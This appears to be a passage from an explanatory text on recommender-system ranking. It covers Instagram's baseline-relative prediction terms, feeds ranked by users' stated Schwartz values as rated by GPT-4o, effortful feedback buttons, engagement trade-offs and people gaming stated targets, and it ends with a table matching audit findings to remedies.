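On Instagram, as in Meituan's marketing slot, predictions partly reflect users' general habits. Predicted likes have a rank correlation of 0.69 with how often the viewer has liked past posts. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta deals with this in Instagram's main feed.

Instagram scores each post with a weighted sum of predictions. For some predictions, engineers added a second term that depends on how far the prediction $p$ exceeds a baseline $b$, such as the viewer's usual rate. One version is

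$$\Delta = p \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\operatorname{logit} p - \operatorname{logit} b)}}, \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose one viewer likes 20% of posts and has a 25% chance of liking this one, while another likes 1% and has a 4% chance. The fraction multiplying $p$ is 0.57 for the first viewer and 0.80 for the second, because the second viewer's chance of liking the post is four times their usual rate, compared with 1.25 times for the first. A viewer's baseline rate is the same for every post they see, so it changes how much likes count relative to other signals, such as time spent, but not the order of posts ranked by predicted likes alone.

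Other baselines are a post's average across viewers and the typical prediction among the posts competing for the same place. For video length, Instagram instead changed the training label, so that the model predicts whether someone's time on a video will exceed the 75th percentile for videos of similar length. This reduced the correlation between prediction and length from 0.22 to about zero.

Many earlier methods remove the baseline. Chen and colleagues argue for keeping the original prediction alongside the new term, because a post that someone is very likely to enjoy deserves a high place even if that person enjoys most posts. They tested six terms in live experiments with four groups of users. One group got both the original prediction and the new term, one got neither, and the other two each got only one of them. Using both did better than using either alone in 11 of 13 comparisons of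 outcomes such as visits and time spent. Not all of these differences were statistically significant, and the researchers didn't readjust the weights for the groups that had only one term.

The gains were small. For predicted shares outside Instagram, visits to the app rose by 0.047% with the original prediction alone, 0.067% with the new term alone and 0.088% with both, compared with using neither. Most of the terms were kept because they increased engagement, so the results don't show that people saw more of what they would say they wanted. Chen and colleagues also make no causal claim about the baselines. A post may exceed the viewer's baseline because it has a striking picture, and the new term would then reward that cue.

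### Ranking by the values people state

A service that ranks by the wrong target can instead rank by something users have said they want. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) did this with 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, achievement, tradition and tolerance. A language model, GPT-4o, rated how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6. Users gave each value a weight from −1 to 1. To score a post, each rating was multiplied by the user's weight for that value, and the results were added up. For a user with a weight of 1 on caring and −0.5 on achievement, a post rated 6 on caring, 2 on achievement and 0 on everything else would score 5.

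On 4,562 posts that people had also rated, GPT-4o's ratings were slightly closer to the average human rating (0.95 points away) than one person's ratings typically were to the average of the others (1.07 points away).

In the first experiment, 141 people saw their own X feed in X's order next to a version ranked by a value they held strongly. They correctly identified the value-ranked version in 76% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. Connection to nature was the easiest value to recognise, and respect for others was the hardest, at no better than chance. In a second experiment, 250 people chose how much weight to give each value, and the feeds became harder to recognise as they adjusted more values. The order of the resulting feeds was almost uncorrelated with X's, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.06.

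Users can recognise a feed without preferring it. A person who values tradition may not want to read about it every evening, and someone who wants posts about gardening may not care which values those posts express. The method also only reordered posts that X had already selected for the user's main feed, so it couldn't add posts that X's ranking had left out.

The language model can introduce proxies of its own. If it rates posts with heart emojis as more caring, the feed will favour those posts. The service should test for this with pairs of posts that differ only in the emojis, just as it would test a film ranker by changing only the thumbnails.

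### A signal that takes some effort

Users already try to steer their feeds by ignoring things they don't want to see more of. This is difficult when the item is tempting, and it takes time to work. Suppose a viewer has to resist tempting films for $n$ visits before the service changes its recommendations. Each of those visits costs her $c$ in lost enjoyment, and each later visit is better by $g$. She breaks even after

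$$H = n\left(1 + \frac{c}{g}\right)$$

visits. If $n = 20$, $c = 1$ and $g = 2$, that is 30 visits. A viewer who thinks only ten visits ahead will give in, and her clicks will teach the service to keep tempting her.

Suppose the service adds a "show me fewer films like this" button behind a short menu. Using it is more trouble than resisting, so $c = 3$. But few people would open the menu on impulse, so the service can treat each use as strong evidence and respond after two visits. The viewer then breaks even after five visits, so one who thinks ten visits ahead will use the button.

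The effort of giving feedback makes the signal clear, but requiring too much would put off nearly everyone. A viewer who presses a button to object to a recommendation should also be able to say why. Otherwise, if she objects to a horror film's misleading thumbnail, the service might conclude that she dislikes horror.

Instagram's "See more" button, which lets users ask for more posts like a recommended one, is a similar signal. Adding a ranking term based on the predicted chance of a tap raised the share of posts from unfollowed accounts that interested viewers by a relative 0.63%. The term also reduced time spent in the feed by 0.118%, and Instagram kept it.

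### Lost engagement and gaming

Following users' stated preferences can reduce engagement. In the film example, a model that ignores faces loses clicks in the original catalogue whenever its plot data are poor. But a service can measure the loss, and it may be small, as with "See more". Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which moving anti-democratic posts down the feed did not measurably reduce engagement. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, some of the time a service loses is time that users would rather have spent elsewhere, and winning it back could eventually drive them away.

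The objection is stronger for a service that earns money from every minute of viewing. Shorter visits might leave users better off but earn the service less, and no training method can resolve that conflict. Before it sees the test results, the service has to decide how much engagement it will give up.

People can also game stated targets. If a feed favours posts that express caring, people who want attention will write posts that sound caring. If a button affects what everyone sees, a studio can pay people to press it under its rivals' films. The service can remove most of the incentive by making each person's button presses affect only their own recommendations. For decisions that affect everyone, it can survey a random sample of users, because studios can't choose who takes part.

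A score built from stated preferences still measures true value imperfectly, so its highest-scoring items need the same checks as a click model's.

### Matching the remedy to the finding

After any of these changes, the service should repeat the audit, including the tests that the old model passed. The last column lists what each remedy is likely to miss.

| Finding from the audit | Remedy to try | What may remain |
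|---|---|---|
| The same film gets more clicks in a higher place | Inverse propensity weighting | Every cue other than position |
| The ranker prefers poor films with a face, although it has good plot data | Tie training | Cues that don't differ within the tied pairs |
| The ranker prefers poor films with a face and has little plot data | Better plot data first, then ties | Reliance on the face wherever plot labels are wrong |
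| Covers attract clicks from viewers who are then disappointed | Training on satisfaction, or the clickbait method's subtraction | Covers that mislead without lowering measured satisfaction |
| The ranker uses features that only reflect who was shown an item | A penalty on item descriptions that reveal the user | Cues that cause clicks, and factors the log doesn't record |
| Scores are wrong for films that nobody saw | Some random exposure, with pseudo-labels checked against it | Proxies in the model that makes the labels |
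| Predictions mostly follow a viewer's habits or a video's length | A separate term for the excess over a baseline, or labels that compare similar items | Cues that lift an item above its baseline |
| The model predicts clicks well, but users don't want what it recommends | Ranking by stated values, or a button that takes some effort | Gaming, and proxies in the model that rates items |
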